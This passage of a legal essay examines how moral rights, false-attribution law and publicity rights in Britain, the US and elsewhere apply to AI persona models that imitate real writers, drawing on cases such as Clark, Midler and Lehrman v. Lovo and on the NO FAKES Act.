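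The treaty defines a work broadly to include "every production in the literary, scientific and artistic domain", including lectures and sermons, though countries may exclude political speeches and may require that a work exist in some fixed form. Hale's essays and recorded lectures qualify, but her opinions and her habit of opening with a statistic do not. This is a problem for celebrities, because a developer can build a bot largely from what other people have written about them. If a celebrity wrote none of that material, the bot has no work of theirs to distort.

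The author keeps this right even when someone else owns the copyright. A publisher that had bought Hale's copyrights could license her essays to an AI company, but it could not waive her right to object to what the company's model did with them. Hale may be able to waive that right herself. Under the UK's *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988*, an author can waive her moral rights in a signed document, even for works she has not yet written.

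The article has come to cover more kinds of action. The 1928 version, which the *Year book of motion pictures* (1930) printed for the film industry, covered only a "deformation, mutilation or other modification" of the work. In 1948 a conference in Brussels added "any other action in relation to the said work", according to the treaty text in the National Library of New Zealand's collection. The addition seems to cover uses that leave the words unchanged, such as printing a pacifist's poem in an army recruiting brochure. British law is narrower and protects a work only against derogatory "treatment", which means adding to, deleting from, altering or adapting it.

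The treaty requires prejudice to the author's honour or reputation, but it defines neither term and leaves remedies to each country. An author who only dislikes what someone has done to her work does not meet this requirement. The protection is therefore weaker than the German one in *Eppler*, where the court started from the politician's own view of his image. Many of the people whose names Grammarly used were journalists, who face a further difficulty in Britain because the right of integrity there does not apply to work made for reporting current events.

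### A rewrite, a patchwork and a new essay

Suppose Hale's best-known essay argues that the city should charge drivers to enter the centre, but only once it runs frequent buses, because otherwise people with no other way to get to work would have to pay.

A magazine uses a persona model to liven up the essay by Hale, an economist, and prints the result under her name. The model drops the passage about buses and adds a joke about drivers. Hale has a good claim because these changes modify her work and will make her look careless to her colleagues, as if she had forgotten about poorer commuters. If the model had only shortened her sentences, she could still show a modification but would struggle to show prejudice, even if she disliked the new rhythm. She would have no British claim against a reader who had the model rewrite the essay and showed the result to nobody, because the right covers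 only versions of a literary work that are published commercially, performed in public or otherwise communicated to the public.

A system that retrieves passages might instead answer a question from a small town with no buses by joining six paragraphs from essays Hale wrote over twenty years. Every sentence is hers, but the answer may recommend a charge she would oppose, because the software used her paragraph on revenue and left out the one on buses. Under British law, deleting from or adding to a work counts as "treatment" of it. The law also protects parts of a work that somebody else has already altered, if readers are likely to regard them as the author's. Hale therefore probably has a claim if the answer makes her look foolish or inconsistent, but not if it represents her fairly. The developer could lower the risk by showing each paragraph as a separate extract with its title and date.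 The Berne Convention permits fair quotation from published works if the quotation names the source and the author.

Suppose that a developer fine-tunes a model on everything Hale has published, and the model writes an essay about cycle lanes, which she has never discussed. The essay has a dry opening and mentions bus timetables, as hers often do, but it contains none of her sentences. If it gets the evidence wrong, it may damage her more than the magazine's rewrite did. Her integrity claim still fails before a court considers damage, because the model has imitated her style, which is not a work, and nobody has modified any of her essays.

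A respectable argument against this result starts from the words added in Brussels. An account of the conference, also in the National Library of New Zealand's collection, describes a desire to "protect works effectively against all derogation". If someone can harm a work without changing its text, a forger can too. Readers judge an author's essays in light of one another, so someone who has read the bad essay on cycle lanes will trust Hale's real one on charging less, even though its words are intact. The developer also used her essays to make the forgery, whereas someone who spreads a rumour about her doesn't use her work.

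But a hostile review also makes readers trust an essay less, and so may a parody that everyone recognises. The forgery differs from the review because readers believe Hale wrote it. The argument is therefore persuasive only when the new essay is presented as hers, and then the real complaint is about authorship. The argument would be most useful in a country with no direct remedy for false authorship, because Article 6bis gives authors an express right to claim authorship of their work but no express right to disown work falsely attributed to them.

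### Section 84 and Alan Clark's diary

Britain has had a direct remedy since the Copyright Act 1956, which created a "tort of misattribution", according to the Open Rights Group's *Moral rights*. The current version, section 84 of the 1988 Act, gives a person the right not to have a literary, dramatic, musical or artistic work falsely attributed to them as author, whether the false statement is "express or implied". Claimants don't need to have written anything before or to show harm to their honour or reputation. The Act excludes computer-generated works from the right of integrity and the right to a credit, but section 84 has no such exclusion, so it could apply to an essay that no human wrote.

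The leading case involved a human imitator. Alan Clark was a Conservative politician and military historian whose diaries were notorious for their candour about his politics and private life. On 27 March 1997 the London Evening Standard began a weekly spoof of them by the journalist Peter Bradshaw. According to O'Hanlon (1998), in *Law report*, the column was headed "Alan Clark's Secret Election Diary", and after that year's general election "Alan Clark's Secret Political Diary", with a photograph of Clark next to the heading. Below the heading, a standfirst, or short introduction, gave a sentence or two about Clark and then explained that Bradshaw, whose name was in capitals, had imagined how Clark might have recorded events.

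The column mixed invention with real places, dates and activities from Clark's life. That May he met the paper's editor, Max Hastings, at the Chelsea Flower Show and asked him to stop. The Irish Times' *Clark wins case over spoof diary using his name* reports that Hastings refused, calling the column "the most popular thing in the newspaper". Clark sued under section 84 and for passing off, the wrong of presenting one's own goods as somebody else's. He objected that the paper had not made clear who was writing, and he feared that people put off by the column would not buy his next volume. He told the court that he did not want to stop the paper parodying his diaries, which had sold 210,000 copies. The publisher replied that the column was too "whimsical and ludicrous" to mislead ordinary people. Its lawyers read out passages from the real diaries that they considered far more salacious than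 the spoof, and suggested that the column had hurt only Clark's "colossal personal vanity".

Mr Justice Lightman had to decide whether a substantial body of readers had believed, or were likely to believe, that Clark was the author, and whether the mistake was more than momentary and inconsequential. A reader misled by the heading but corrected by the next line would not count. For passing off, Clark also had to show that he had an established reputation as an author and that the column had damaged it or was likely to. According to *Clark scores a victory but strikes a blow* (Marks, 1998), he produced 22 witnesses whom the column had misled, including three Conservative MPs.

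The judge found for Clark and wrote that he would have done so even without those witnesses. The page gave conflicting messages about the author. The heading and photograph pointed to Clark, but the standfirst pointed to Bradshaw, and people were likely to skim the Standard rather than study it. In the judge's view, the newspaper had "succeeded too well in making the articles look real", and it was no defence that a more "literate, careful, perspicacious, wary or prudent" reader would have understood that Bradshaw wrote them.

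The court applied a different test to those conflicting messages for each claim. According to the case digest *Alan Kenneth McKenzie Clark v Associated Newspapers Ltd*, Clark could win on passing off if one reasonable reading of the page would mislead a substantial number of people, even if other readers understood it correctly. For false attribution under section 84, the court had to decide on a single meaning. A page that half its readers misunderstand could therefore be passing off without being false attribution. Clark succeeded on both claims.

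On 21 January 1998 Lightman granted an injunction against publishing the column in its existing form and ordered an inquiry into damages. The Standard also faced about £250,000 in legal costs. It could still imitate the diaries as closely as it liked, provided that it did not attribute the imitations to Clark and made it sufficiently clear that Bradshaw was the author. The paper announced that the column would return the next day, with "Not" in front of Clark's name and his eyes blacked out in the photograph.

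The ruling alarmed satirists. Bradshaw predicted that politicians would use it to suppress criticism, and Ian Hislop, editor of the satirical magazine Private Eye, told Marks that the case should never have come to court. Their concern was reasonable, because parody relies on close imitation and a blunt label can spoil the joke. But the injunction concerned the layout of the page, and Bradshaw kept all his material.

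The most useful part of *Clark* for persona models is its treatment of the line naming the real writer. The line correctly named Bradshaw, in capitals directly above the article, but this was not enough to cancel the heading and the photograph. Grammarly's disclaimer was much harder to find. Even so, the experts whose names Grammarly used would have had trouble with a British claim under section 84. Subscribers knew that the comments they had asked for came from software, so few can have thought that Stephen King was writing them. They might have believed that he had approved the comments, but approving a text is different from writing it. A comment such as "Sharpen the opening" is also probably too short to count as a literary work, and a court would have to decide whether a text generated for one subscriber reaches the public.

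Section 84 fits better when someone publishes longer machine-written texts under a real author's name. Geddes, a legal scholar, describes creators who have found AI-generated works on sale under their names in online marketplaces. For some kinds of dealing, including communicating a text to the public, section 84 applies only to people who knew or had reason to believe that the attribution was false. A seller who had generated the text could hardly deny knowing this, but a marketplace that only hosted the listing might be able to.

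### The United States: Gilliam, the Visual Artists Rights Act and Dastar

American law has no equivalent of section 84 and gives writers no general right of integrity. For a time, one court gave them something close to that right. The American network ABC had obtained three Monty Python programmes through the BBC and planned to cut several minutes from each half-hour, although the comedians' contract required the BBC to show them whole. In 1976 a federal appeals court acknowledged that American copyright law "does not recognize moral rights", in a passage quoted by the Berkman Klein Center's *Gilliam v. American Broadcasting Co*, but it still ordered a preliminary injunction against ABC. Judge Lumbard wrote that the cuts impaired "the integrity of the original work".

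The court relied partly on section 43(a) of the Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute, which forbids sellers to mislead buyers about where goods come from. According to the law firm Finnegan, the court found that ABC was presenting a "mere caricature" of the group's talents to the public as the group's own work. By that reasoning, Hale could have sued the magazine that printed the rewritten essay under her name.

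An author who still owns her copyright can also use it to control adaptations. *AI, Artists, and Anti-Moral Rights* (Bambauer and Woods, 2024) gives the example of Lin-Manuel Miranda, who in 2022 obtained damages and a written apology from a Texas church that had performed his musical *Hamilton* without a licence and rewritten its lyrics. Copyright would also help Hale against the rewrite, but not against the essay on cycle lanes, because that essay doesn't adapt an existing work.

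The United States joined the Berne Convention in 1989 and at first insisted that its existing laws satisfied Article 6bis. It then passed the Visual Artists Rights Act of 1990, which protects only works of fine art, such as paintings and limited-edition prints, and does not cover writing. Bambauer and Woods report a consensus that this protection falls short of the treaty's requirements. They also describe a 1988 law that required anyone distributing a materially altered version of certain classic films to add a label stating that the original director and screenwriter had played no part in the changes. Congress repealed the requirement four years later.

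In 2003 the Supreme Court ruled out much of what *Gilliam* had allowed. Twentieth Century Fox had let the copyright lapse in a television series based on General Eisenhower's war memoir, *Crusade in Europe*. A company called Dastar edited the footage and sold it as its own, without mentioning Fox. In *Dastar Corp. v. Twentieth Century Fox Film Corp*, Scalia (2003) considered whether section 43(a) "prevents the unaccredited copying of a work", and the court held that it does not. Mondaq's *Supreme Court Holds That Lanham Act Does Not Protect The Right* (2003) explains that the "origin" of goods means whoever produced the physical objects on sale, not the author of the ideas or words in them. Dastar had made its own videotapes, so it had not lied about their origin. Sunder (2003), in *In a Trademark Case, The Supreme Court Recognizes That Art Flows*, highlights the justices' reluctance to make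 sellers trace every contributor to a work back through the "Nile and all its tributaries".

Someone who publishes a model's essay as Hale's adds a false credit, which seems worse than leaving out a true one, as Dastar did, because it deceives readers about what they are buying. But the court's definition of origin also weakens Hale's case, because a publisher that prints a book of model-written essays is the origin of the physical book, whoever's name is on the cover. She would do better to argue that the cover falsely implies her approval, which is a separate ground under trademark law and close to the state laws on commercial use of a name.

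Another federal statute, section 1202 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, offers little protection against an essay that merely imitates Hale's style. It forbids removing an author's name and similar information from a work, or supplying false information of this kind. But the ban on false information applies only to someone who intends to cause, help or hide copyright infringement, and merely imitating Hale's style infringes no copyright. Courts do not seem inclined to expand the section. In September 2026 the federal appeals court for the western states refused to turn it into a broader source of liability, as Mullin (2026) reports in *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*.

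### Models trained on one author's books

Until recently, AI imitations were poor enough to give authors some comfort. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) tested whether they still are. They asked graduates of leading American creative-writing programmes and three AI models to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 acclaimed authors, including Margaret Atwood, Salman Rushdie and Han Kang. Readers then compared a human passage with an AI one, without knowing which was which, and chose which was closer to the author's style and which was better written. The readers were 28 people with the same training as the human writers and 516 college-educated members of the public.

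When the models were given only instructions and a few examples, the trained readers strongly preferred the human imitations, and the general readers had no clear preference on style. The researchers then fine-tuned ChatGPT separately on the complete works of each of 30 authors. After that, the trained readers chose the AI passage as the closer match in style about 74% of the time, and the general readers about 80%. The paper reports the first result as an odds ratio of 8.16, which makes the preference look stronger than it was because it divides the odds of choosing the AI passage (nearly 3 to 1) by the odds of choosing the human one (nearly 1 to 3). On quality, the trained readers preferred the AI passage 58% of the time and the general readers 70%. An AI-detection program caught 97% of the passages from the instructed models but only 3% of those from the fine-tuned ones.

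The median cost of training a model and generating a novel's length of raw text was $81 per author. Within the range tested, authors with more published work were no easier to imitate than those with less, so a short bibliography is little protection. But the models were competing with other imitators, not with Atwood or Rushdie themselves, and over a page rather than a book. The results show that a fine-tuned model can imitate an author better than a trained writer can, but not that readers would mistake its work for the author's or that the author would agree with what it says.

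A follow-up, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), found the same reversal among expert readers. When told what they had preferred, many of these writers said the value of writing lies in the process and intention behind it rather than in the quality of the text. The paper calls what the models do "style extraction" and warns that it could flood the market for human writing, but accepts that copyright does not protect style as such.

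Legal scholars broadly agree on that last point but disagree about what to do instead. Geddes separates two complaints that authors tend to conflate. One is that people attribute machine-made work to them, and the other is that developers train models on their books without crediting them. Geddes would restore authors' ability to sue for false attribution under section 43(a), which *Dastar* restricted, arguing that an author's name works much like a brand. But Geddes thinks a general duty to give credit would be unworkable and that powerful copyright owners could use it to suppress similar work, so the remedy should cover only "affirmative misrepresentations". This is close to the line in *Clark*, where Bradshaw could keep writing in that style if he dropped the byline.

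To address the missing credit, Geddes (2026) suggests that Congress could require AI companies to list copyrighted training data in each output's metadata (descriptive information stored with a file). That might lead readers of an imitation to the original author. With a persona model, it could also mislead them, because a file that names Ruth Hale as a source may look like one she helped make.

Bambauer and Woods doubt that Congress will pass anything resembling moral rights for AI output, because it has consistently resisted them for everything else. They advise reformers to talk about lost income rather than personal dignity, and to rely on trademark law rather than copyright. The NO FAKES Act, one of the bills they discuss, would protect a person's voice and visual likeness, so it would not cover the essay on cycle lanes.

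### A German ruling on altered lyrics

A German ruling comes closest to applying these ideas to a chatbot. GEMA, the society that collects royalties for German songwriters, sued OpenAI after ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics of well-known songs, with changes in places. Most of the case concerned copying, and a Munich court ruled for GEMA on that part on 11 November 2025. GEMA had also claimed that attributing altered lyrics to their authors violated the general right of personality, the right at issue in *Soraya* and *Eppler*. Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) reports that the court dismissed this claim, and the European Audiovisual Observatory notes that it was the only one to fail. According to JUVE Patent's *Open AI must pay GEMA licence fee for ChatGPT*, the judges found that no incorrect attribution had resulted. If that was the reason, the court did not decide whether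 a chatbot would violate this right by attributing lyrics it had altered to the original songwriter.

The part of the case that GEMA won could still affect persona models. The court held that the model itself contained the lyrics, because simple requests were enough to make it output them. An author might argue that a model fine-tuned on her essays contains them too, and that whatever it writes is therefore an action in relation to her work. But the court relied on comparing the output with the original lyrics, and an essay on cycle lanes would match nothing Hale had written. A week earlier, in *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, a London court had found that an image model that had never stored copies of the training pictures was not itself an infringing copy.

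OpenAI also argued that the users who had typed the requests were responsible for the output. The Munich court rejected this because OpenAI had chosen the training data, designed the model and run the service, while the users had asked only simple questions. Superhuman's chief executive made a related argument when he told Nilay Patel that Expert Review's names had come from popular language models. The Munich court's reasoning would not help a company in that position, but the case concerned copied lyrics rather than borrowed names, and Taylor Wessing expected an appeal.

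## The right of publicity

Julia Angwin relied on the right of publicity against Grammarly's owner, since libel law and moral rights would not have helped her much. This right, found mainly in US state law, lets people control commercial use of their name, likeness, voice or identity. It does not depend on the quality of an imitation, so a company that sells advice under a writer's name without asking infringes it even if the advice is excellent.

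More than 30 states have right-of-publicity statutes, according to Schneider (2026) in *Grammarly Suit Flags Right Of Publicity As Key AI Issue*, and the statutes differ widely. Angwin, quoted in FlowingData (2026), objects that some states protect only celebrities and some forbid only use in advertising.

### What a plaintiff must prove in New York and California

In 1902 New York's highest court held that a young woman had no claim against a flour company that had put her portrait on its advertising posters. The legislature responded with the statute that is now sections 50 and 51 of the Civil Rights Law, and New York's courts still recognise no right of publicity beyond that statute. California has a statute, section 3344 of its Civil Code, and a broader right that its judges developed.

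| | New York, sections 50 and 51 | California, section 3344 | California common law |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the defendant used | Name, portrait, picture, likeness or voice | Name, voice, signature, photograph or likeness | Identity, in any form |
| For what purpose | Advertising or trade, within New York | On or in products, or to advertise or sell goods or services | The defendant's advantage |
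| State of mind | None required, though knowing use allows extra damages | Knowing use | None required |
| Consent that defeats the claim | Written | Prior | Any valid consent |
| Injury | Not a separate element | Required, with a minimum award of $750 | Required |

In *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc.*, Judge Oetken (2025) took "trade" in New York law to mean a use that would draw customers to the business. It does not include news or other matters of public interest. Because the California statute requires knowing use, a company might escape liability under it if its general chatbot began answering as Ruth Hale without anyone at the company having planned it. The company would have a harder time defending against the other two claims.

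None of these claims requires the plaintiff to prove that the imitation is accurate. If her name appears on the product, she only has to point to it to show that the defendant used her identity. Resemblance matters when there is no name, because she then has to prove that the identity used was hers rather than someone else's or no real person's.

### Midler, Waits and White

Three decisions by the federal appeals court for the western states show how far "identity" extends when the defendant used no name, recording or photograph. All three applied California law to advertisements.

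In *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988), Ford's advertising agency wanted Bette Midler to sing "Do You Want to Dance" in a car commercial, but her manager refused. The agency had a licence for the song, so it hired Ula Hedwig, one of Midler's former backing singers, and told her to sound as much as possible like Midler's record. Many people who heard the commercial thought it was Midler. The court held that section 3344 did not apply, because the voice was Hedwig's and a "likeness" is a visual image. But it allowed a common-law claim against sellers who deliberately imitate a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice to sell a product. It called the voice "one of the most palpable ways identity is manifested", a line that Oetken quotes. A voice clone is in the same position as Hedwig's imitation, since it makes new sounds rather than replaying old ones.

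Tom Waits refuses on principle to make commercials. In 1988 Frito-Lay's advertising agency hired a musician who could copy his gravelly voice for a corn chip radio advertisement modelled on his song "Step Right Up". A jury awarded Waits about $2.5 million, mostly in punitive damages, and an appeals court upheld nearly all of it in *Waits v. Frito-Lay, Inc.* (1992). The court also approved the trial judge's instructions to the jury. Under those instructions, anyone could borrow Waits's musical style, and Frito-Lay was liable only if the singer sounded so much like him that listeners who knew his voice believed he was performing, not if the advertisement merely reminded them of him.

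The court went furthest in *White v. Samsung Electronics America, Inc.* (1992). Vanna White turned the letters on the television game show *Wheel of Fortune*. Samsung ran a magazine advertisement, set in the future, showing a robot in a blonde wig, gown and jewellery beside a board like the one on the show. The court held that the robot was not White's "likeness" under section 3344 but let her common-law claim go to trial. The wig and gown alone could have suggested many women, but together with the board they identified White. Judge Alex Kozinski, who wanted the court to rehear the case, objected that the decision gave celebrities control over anything that reminds the public of them.

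These cases offer limited help to someone a model imitates only in writing. Suppose a company removed Ruth Hale's name from its chatbot but advertised it with her career history and her best-known slogan. If California law applied, *White* would give her an argument. If only the chatbot's prose resembled hers, the distinction between voice and style in *Waits* would weigh against her, because a court would probably treat her sentence rhythms as style. Kozinski's objection is also stronger for writing than for robots, because writers have always learned by imitating one another. Law360's *Jason Isbell Says Suno Exploits Identities Like 'The Borg'* describes another test of the right's limits, a proposed class action in Massachusetts in which musicians accuse the AI music generator Suno of exploiting their "identifying attributes".

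The singers had to show that the imitators sounded like them. This is different from fidelity, which is how well an imitation matches what its source says, believes or would say. Both commercials failed on fidelity, since Midler's manager had turned the job down and Waits despised such work, but this did not defeat the singers' claims. In Waits's case the mismatch increased the harm, because listeners who recognised the voice would think he had abandoned a principle. Most of his compensation was for distress and damage to his standing.

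### Lehrman v. Lovo

Lovo sells software that reads scripts aloud in synthetic voices. Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, voice actors in New York, allege that the company obtained their voices by deception. Anonymous clients on Fiverr, a marketplace for freelance work, hired Sage in 2019 for $400 and Lehrman in 2020 for $1,200. Lehrman's client promised to use the recordings only for internal academic research. Sage's client said hers were test scripts for radio advertisements and that nobody outside would hear them. The clients were a Lovo employee and, the actors allege, one of Lovo's founders. In July 2023 the two actors heard a podcast with a narrator who sounded just like Lehrman. They discovered that Lovo was selling a clone of his voice as "Kyle Snow" and one of hers as "Sally Coleman".

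On 10 July 2025, Oetken ruled on Lovo's motion to dismiss. As in Starbuck's case against Google, the judge had to take the allegations as true, so he did not decide whether Lovo did anything wrong.

The publicity claims under sections 50 and 51 survived. Lovo argued that because the legislature had passed a provision on digital replicas of dead people in 2021, it must have meant to leave living people out. Oetken rejected this. New York's highest court had already held in 2018, when the actress Lindsay Lohan sued over a video game character, that a computer-generated image can count as a "portrait" of a living person, so the legislature had no gap to fill for the living. Oetken saw no reason to read "voice" more narrowly than "portrait". Lohan lost because the character was not recognisably her, but several professionals swore that they recognised the clones of Lehrman and Sage. The clones'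 invented names therefore did not protect Lovo, and its advertising of its voices as "practically indistinguishable" from real ones became evidence against it.

Lovo also argued that the actors had sued too late. New York allows one year from the first publication, and Lovo had published material with the cloned voices well over a year before the actors sued. But a new publication starts a new one-year period, and Oetken thought this might apply because the software kept producing new recordings. A person imitated by a model that writes a new answer to every question could make the same argument.

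The consumer protection claims survived because Lovo had promised its subscribers full commercial rights to the voices. If New York law requires the actors' written consent, that promise was false, and subscribers who used the clones commercially could themselves face claims. Lehrman and Sage could sue over a promise made to other people because they competed with Lovo and alleged that it had cost them business.

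The contract claims survived too. Lovo argued that New York requires a signed written agreement for promises of this kind, but the Fiverr messages specified the price, the recordings and the limits on their use. Oetken held that the agents' use of screen names did not release Lovo from what they had agreed.

The actors also sued under section 43(a) of the Lanham Act, the trademark provision that Monty Python had used against ABC. Oetken accepted that a voice can sometimes work like a trademark, and that the plaintiff need not be a celebrity. But a trademark identifies who made a product, and for a voice actor the voice is the product. He compared the case to an earlier one about a calendar with photographs of the baseball player Babe Ruth, in which the court had held that the pictures showed the calendar's contents, not its publisher. Oetken also worried about newcomers who happened to sound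 like Lehrman, since trademark law does not require intent to copy. The false advertising claim failed because Lovo had openly sold the voices as clones. Lovo had falsely claimed to hold the necessary rights, but this part of the Act covers only misdescriptions of a product's "nature, characteristics, qualities, or geographic origin".

Of the four copyright claims, only Sage's claim over her original recording, part of which Lovo had played to investors, survived intact. The claim over the clones' output failed because the Copyright Act expressly permits new recordings that imitate the sounds of an old one, however closely. The claim that Lovo had helped its customers infringe failed with it. Oetken dismissed the claim about training because the actors had never explained what training was, but he let them try again. He also dismissed their claims for fraud, conversion, unjust enrichment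 and unfair competition.

Schneider was still citing the opinion in March 2026 when advising companies about AI voice clones. Oetken took the actors' allegations as true, and they would still have to prove them. His reasoning suits voices better than prose, because New York's statute lists "voice" but not writing style. A writer whose name is on the product doesn't need to compare prose to voice, since the statute also lists "name".

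### Angwin's suit against Superhuman

Angwin's complaint, *Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc* (2026), makes four claims: one under California's common law; one under section 3344; one under New York's sections 50 and 51; and, as an alternative, unjust enrichment. She wants to represent everyone in the United States whose name Expert Review used without consent, with a separate group for New York residents. She asks for damages, a permanent injunction and the revenue Superhuman gained by using the names. She says she lost control over her name, was not paid, and was associated with work whose quality she could not check.

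The complaint also alleges that she may disagree with the advice, and that a student who followed it and got a bad grade might blame her. These allegations help show injury, but her claims do not depend on them.

Superhuman's first possible defense seems weak. It could argue that it did not use Angwin's name for trade, because users could not choose their reviewer and presumably few subscribed to get her. But in *Lovo*, Oetken accepted that tutorials could count as trade if they made the software more appealing to customers, and expert names on a paid feature plausibly have the same effect.

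The company could also argue that the names are information, like the names in a bibliography. ZoomInfo, which sells access to profiles of professionals, made a related argument in *Martinez v ZoomInfo Technologies Inc Order Denying MTD* (2022), claiming that its use of a woman's profile was "newsworthy" and so exempt from section 3344. The court refused to dismiss her case. Superhuman's argument would face a further difficulty, because much of the advice referred to nothing Angwin had published. Superhuman might also argue that federal copyright law displaces her claims because the feature drew on published writing. Knowing Machines' *Young v. NeoCortext* recounts how a California judge rejected that defence in 2023, in a reality-television contestant's suit against the maker of a face-swapping app. The judge also considered California's defence for transformative uses, which depends on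 how much a work adds to the identity it uses.

A disclaimer such as "inspired by" should not affect liability under New York's statute, because the statute requires the person's written consent whether or not customers are confused.

The more serious problem is which state's law applies. Schneider reports that most courts use the law of the state where the person named lives. Angwin lives in New York, so a court might reject both of her California claims. It might also reject her unjust enrichment claim, because Oetken held in *Lovo* that New York's statute displaces such claims. To avoid this, she alleges in the complaint that Superhuman built and ran the feature mainly from its California headquarters. Her New York claim would survive either way, but the nationwide class might not. Hundreds of experts from dozens of states could have different rights, and some might have none, which would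 make it hard to try their cases together.

The court does not appear to have ruled in the case as of early December 2026. Authors Alliance's *Will the Grammarly Lawsuit Show Us Yet Another Area Where Existing Law* (2026) argues that the suit may show that existing law is enough, without a new federal statute such as the NO FAKES Act. That is probably right in New York and California for a paid product that prints real names. It is less clear for people in states with narrower laws, but the federal bill would not help them with a product like Expert Review.

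### The NO FAKES Act of 2026

The NO FAKES Act has come up four times in about three years, counting a 2023 draft, according to Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* (2026). The current text, the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), would give every individual a federal right to authorise digital replicas of their voice or visual likeness. It defines a digital replica as a "newly created, computer-generated, highly realistic electronic representation" that people can readily identify as a particular individual's voice or appearance. The replica must be in a sound recording, image, audiovisual work or transmission in which the person did not actually perform or appear, or in a version that materially alters a real performance.

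The right would be a property right, but a living person could not sell it outright or lose it in bankruptcy. They could only license it, for up to ten years at a time, in a signed document with a reasonably specific description of the intended uses. The committee removed a provision that would have let an adult's representative sign instead. A licence from someone under 18 would need a court's approval, could last no more than five years, and would end when the person turned 18. Union agreements that deal with digital replicas would be exempt from these limits.

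One clause allows a replica already in a recording or film to stay in use after the licence ends, on the licence's terms. This makes sense for a finished film, but a chatbot with a licensed voice makes new recordings every day, and the clause does not clearly cover recordings made after the licence expires. A source who licenses a talking persona model would do well to settle this in the contract.

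The bill would prohibit making an unauthorised replica available to the public. It would also prohibit offering a product that is designed or marketed mainly to produce unauthorised replicas of specifically identified people, or that has little other commercial use. The maker of a general voice generator would therefore not be liable merely because customers misused it. Companies and individuals would be liable only if they knew the replica was unauthorised or deliberately avoided finding out, and most platforms would be liable only after receiving a notice. The minimum award would be $5,000 per work against an individual and $25,000 against most companies. It could reach $750,000 per work against a platform that has made no good-faith effort to comply.

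For most people the useful part would be the duty on platforms to take replicas down, which is how Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) summarises the bill. It would work in steps:

1. The person depicted, or someone acting for them, sends a signed notice that identifies the material and states a good-faith belief that its use is unauthorised and that no exclusion applies.
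2. The platform removes the material as soon as is technically and practically feasible and tells both sides. A site that mainly hosts users' uploads must also remove matching copies that people post later, which it finds by comparing digital fingerprints.
3. The uploader may send a counter-notice, with a notarised signature and a statement under penalty of perjury, explaining why the removal was a mistake.
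4. The platform may then restore the material after at least 14 days, unless the person depicted has sued.

In the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act*, the sponsors present the counter-notice as a protection for free speech. The protection is limited, because an uploader must find a notary and accept the jurisdiction of a federal court, and even then the platform can choose to leave the material down. The penalty of at least $25,000 for knowingly false notices is a better deterrent, and it also applies to anyone who sends a notice without first considering the exclusions in good faith.

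The exclusions cover news reports, commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire, parody and fleeting uses. Documentaries and biographical works are also exempt unless they give the false impression of being authentic recordings. None of these exclusions applies to sexually explicit material. Labelling a replica as unauthorised or AI-generated is not a defence. The committee added protection for purely coincidental resemblances, but only for resemblances to people who are not publicly known or whose voice or appearance has no commercial value.

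This bill covers only "highly realistic" imitations, so a crude one falls outside the definition. It covers realistic imitations whether or not they are accurate. Without Ruth Hale's permission, a convincing video of her reading her own published essay word for word would be as unlawful as one in which she recommends a motorway.

The definition does not cover text. Suppose that an American company fine-tunes a model on Hale's essays and sells city councils a subscription to "Ask Ruth Hale", a chatbot that answers officials' questions in writing, in the first person and under her name. Officials rely on its answers, some of which she would reject. The company has used her name, her reputation and arguably her way of thinking, but it has produced nothing recognisable as her voice or face, so it would not need an exclusion. Hale might argue that text sent over the internet is a "transmission"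 and that her prose is her "voice", but the surrounding words, about recordings and performances, point to actual sound. If the company then added a button that read the same answers aloud in a clone of her voice, the bill would cover the audio but not the text.

The bill doesn't cover Expert Review for the same reason. Hale and Angwin would keep their state-law claims over their names, because the bill overrides only state claims about voice and visual likeness. It also preserves state laws on digital replicas that existed by 2 January 2025. There is some reason to limit the bill to voice and face, since a forged recording can deceive someone who would doubt a written quotation, but that doesn't justify ignoring names. A rule against selling a chatbot under a real person's name without consent would leave everyone free to write in that person's style.

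The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the NO FAKES Act by a unanimous voice vote on 18 June 2026, as Holland & Knight (2026) report. Cogent Strategies' *Your Face, Your Voice, Your Right* (2026) notes that three Republican senators, Mike Lee, Ted Cruz and Eric Schmitt, still raised free-speech concerns. On 30 September, Cruz single-handedly blocked a bill by Marsha Blackburn that would let people sue over AI deepfakes, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). That bill was apparently the NO FAKES Act, which will lapse unless both houses pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

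### Tennessee, Denmark and India

Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 was the first state law against AI voice clones. It added voice to the state's existing protection for names, photographs and likenesses, and defines a voice as a sound, real or simulated, that people can attribute to a particular individual. The Act puts the result of *Midler* into statute without requiring that the person be a well-known singer. It also covers people who distribute tools whose main purpose is to make unauthorised imitations. Its new protections are for voice and likeness, so a written persona would have to come under the older rule on using someone's name to advertise or sell.

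In 2025 the Danish government proposed an amendment to its Copyright Act that would let anyone object when others publish realistic digital imitations of their physical characteristics, such as their face or voice, without consent. Unlike New York's statute, the draft does not require a commercial purpose, so it would cover a cruel video that someone made for free. It allows satire and parody. It would not cover "Ask Ruth Hale", because a chatbot that only writes does not imitate physical characteristics.

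Indian courts have gone further towards protecting the whole persona. In *Anil Kapoor v. Simply Life India* (2023), the Delhi High Court ordered websites and unknown defendants to stop exploiting the Bollywood actor's name, image, voice and other features of his persona for profit, including through AI. The order also covered his catchphrase, "jhakaas", roughly Hindi slang for "fantastic". The judge accepted that genuine criticism, satire and parody were lawful. The court made this interim order before the defendants had argued their side, so it is weaker authority than a judgment after trial. But it comes closer than the American bill to covering text. A company that sold a written chatbot under Kapoor's name, with his catchphrase in its answers, could breach the order even if he agreed with everything it said.

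## Parody, criticism and political speech in another person's voice

The Delhi judge who protected Anil Kapoor's catchphrase still left people free to make fun of him. Most legal systems allow this because hardly anyone would license their own ridicule, and a rule that always required consent would leave the public with only flattering imitations. In the United States, a speaker can usually put words in a public figure's mouth without permission if reasonable people would not take the words as fact. When the complaint is about commercial use of a person's identity, courts instead ask whether the speaker has used that person as raw material for an original work. A persona model that closely matches its source can be hard to defend under either test, because people may take its output as fact and it may add little that is original.

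### Hustler v. Falwell

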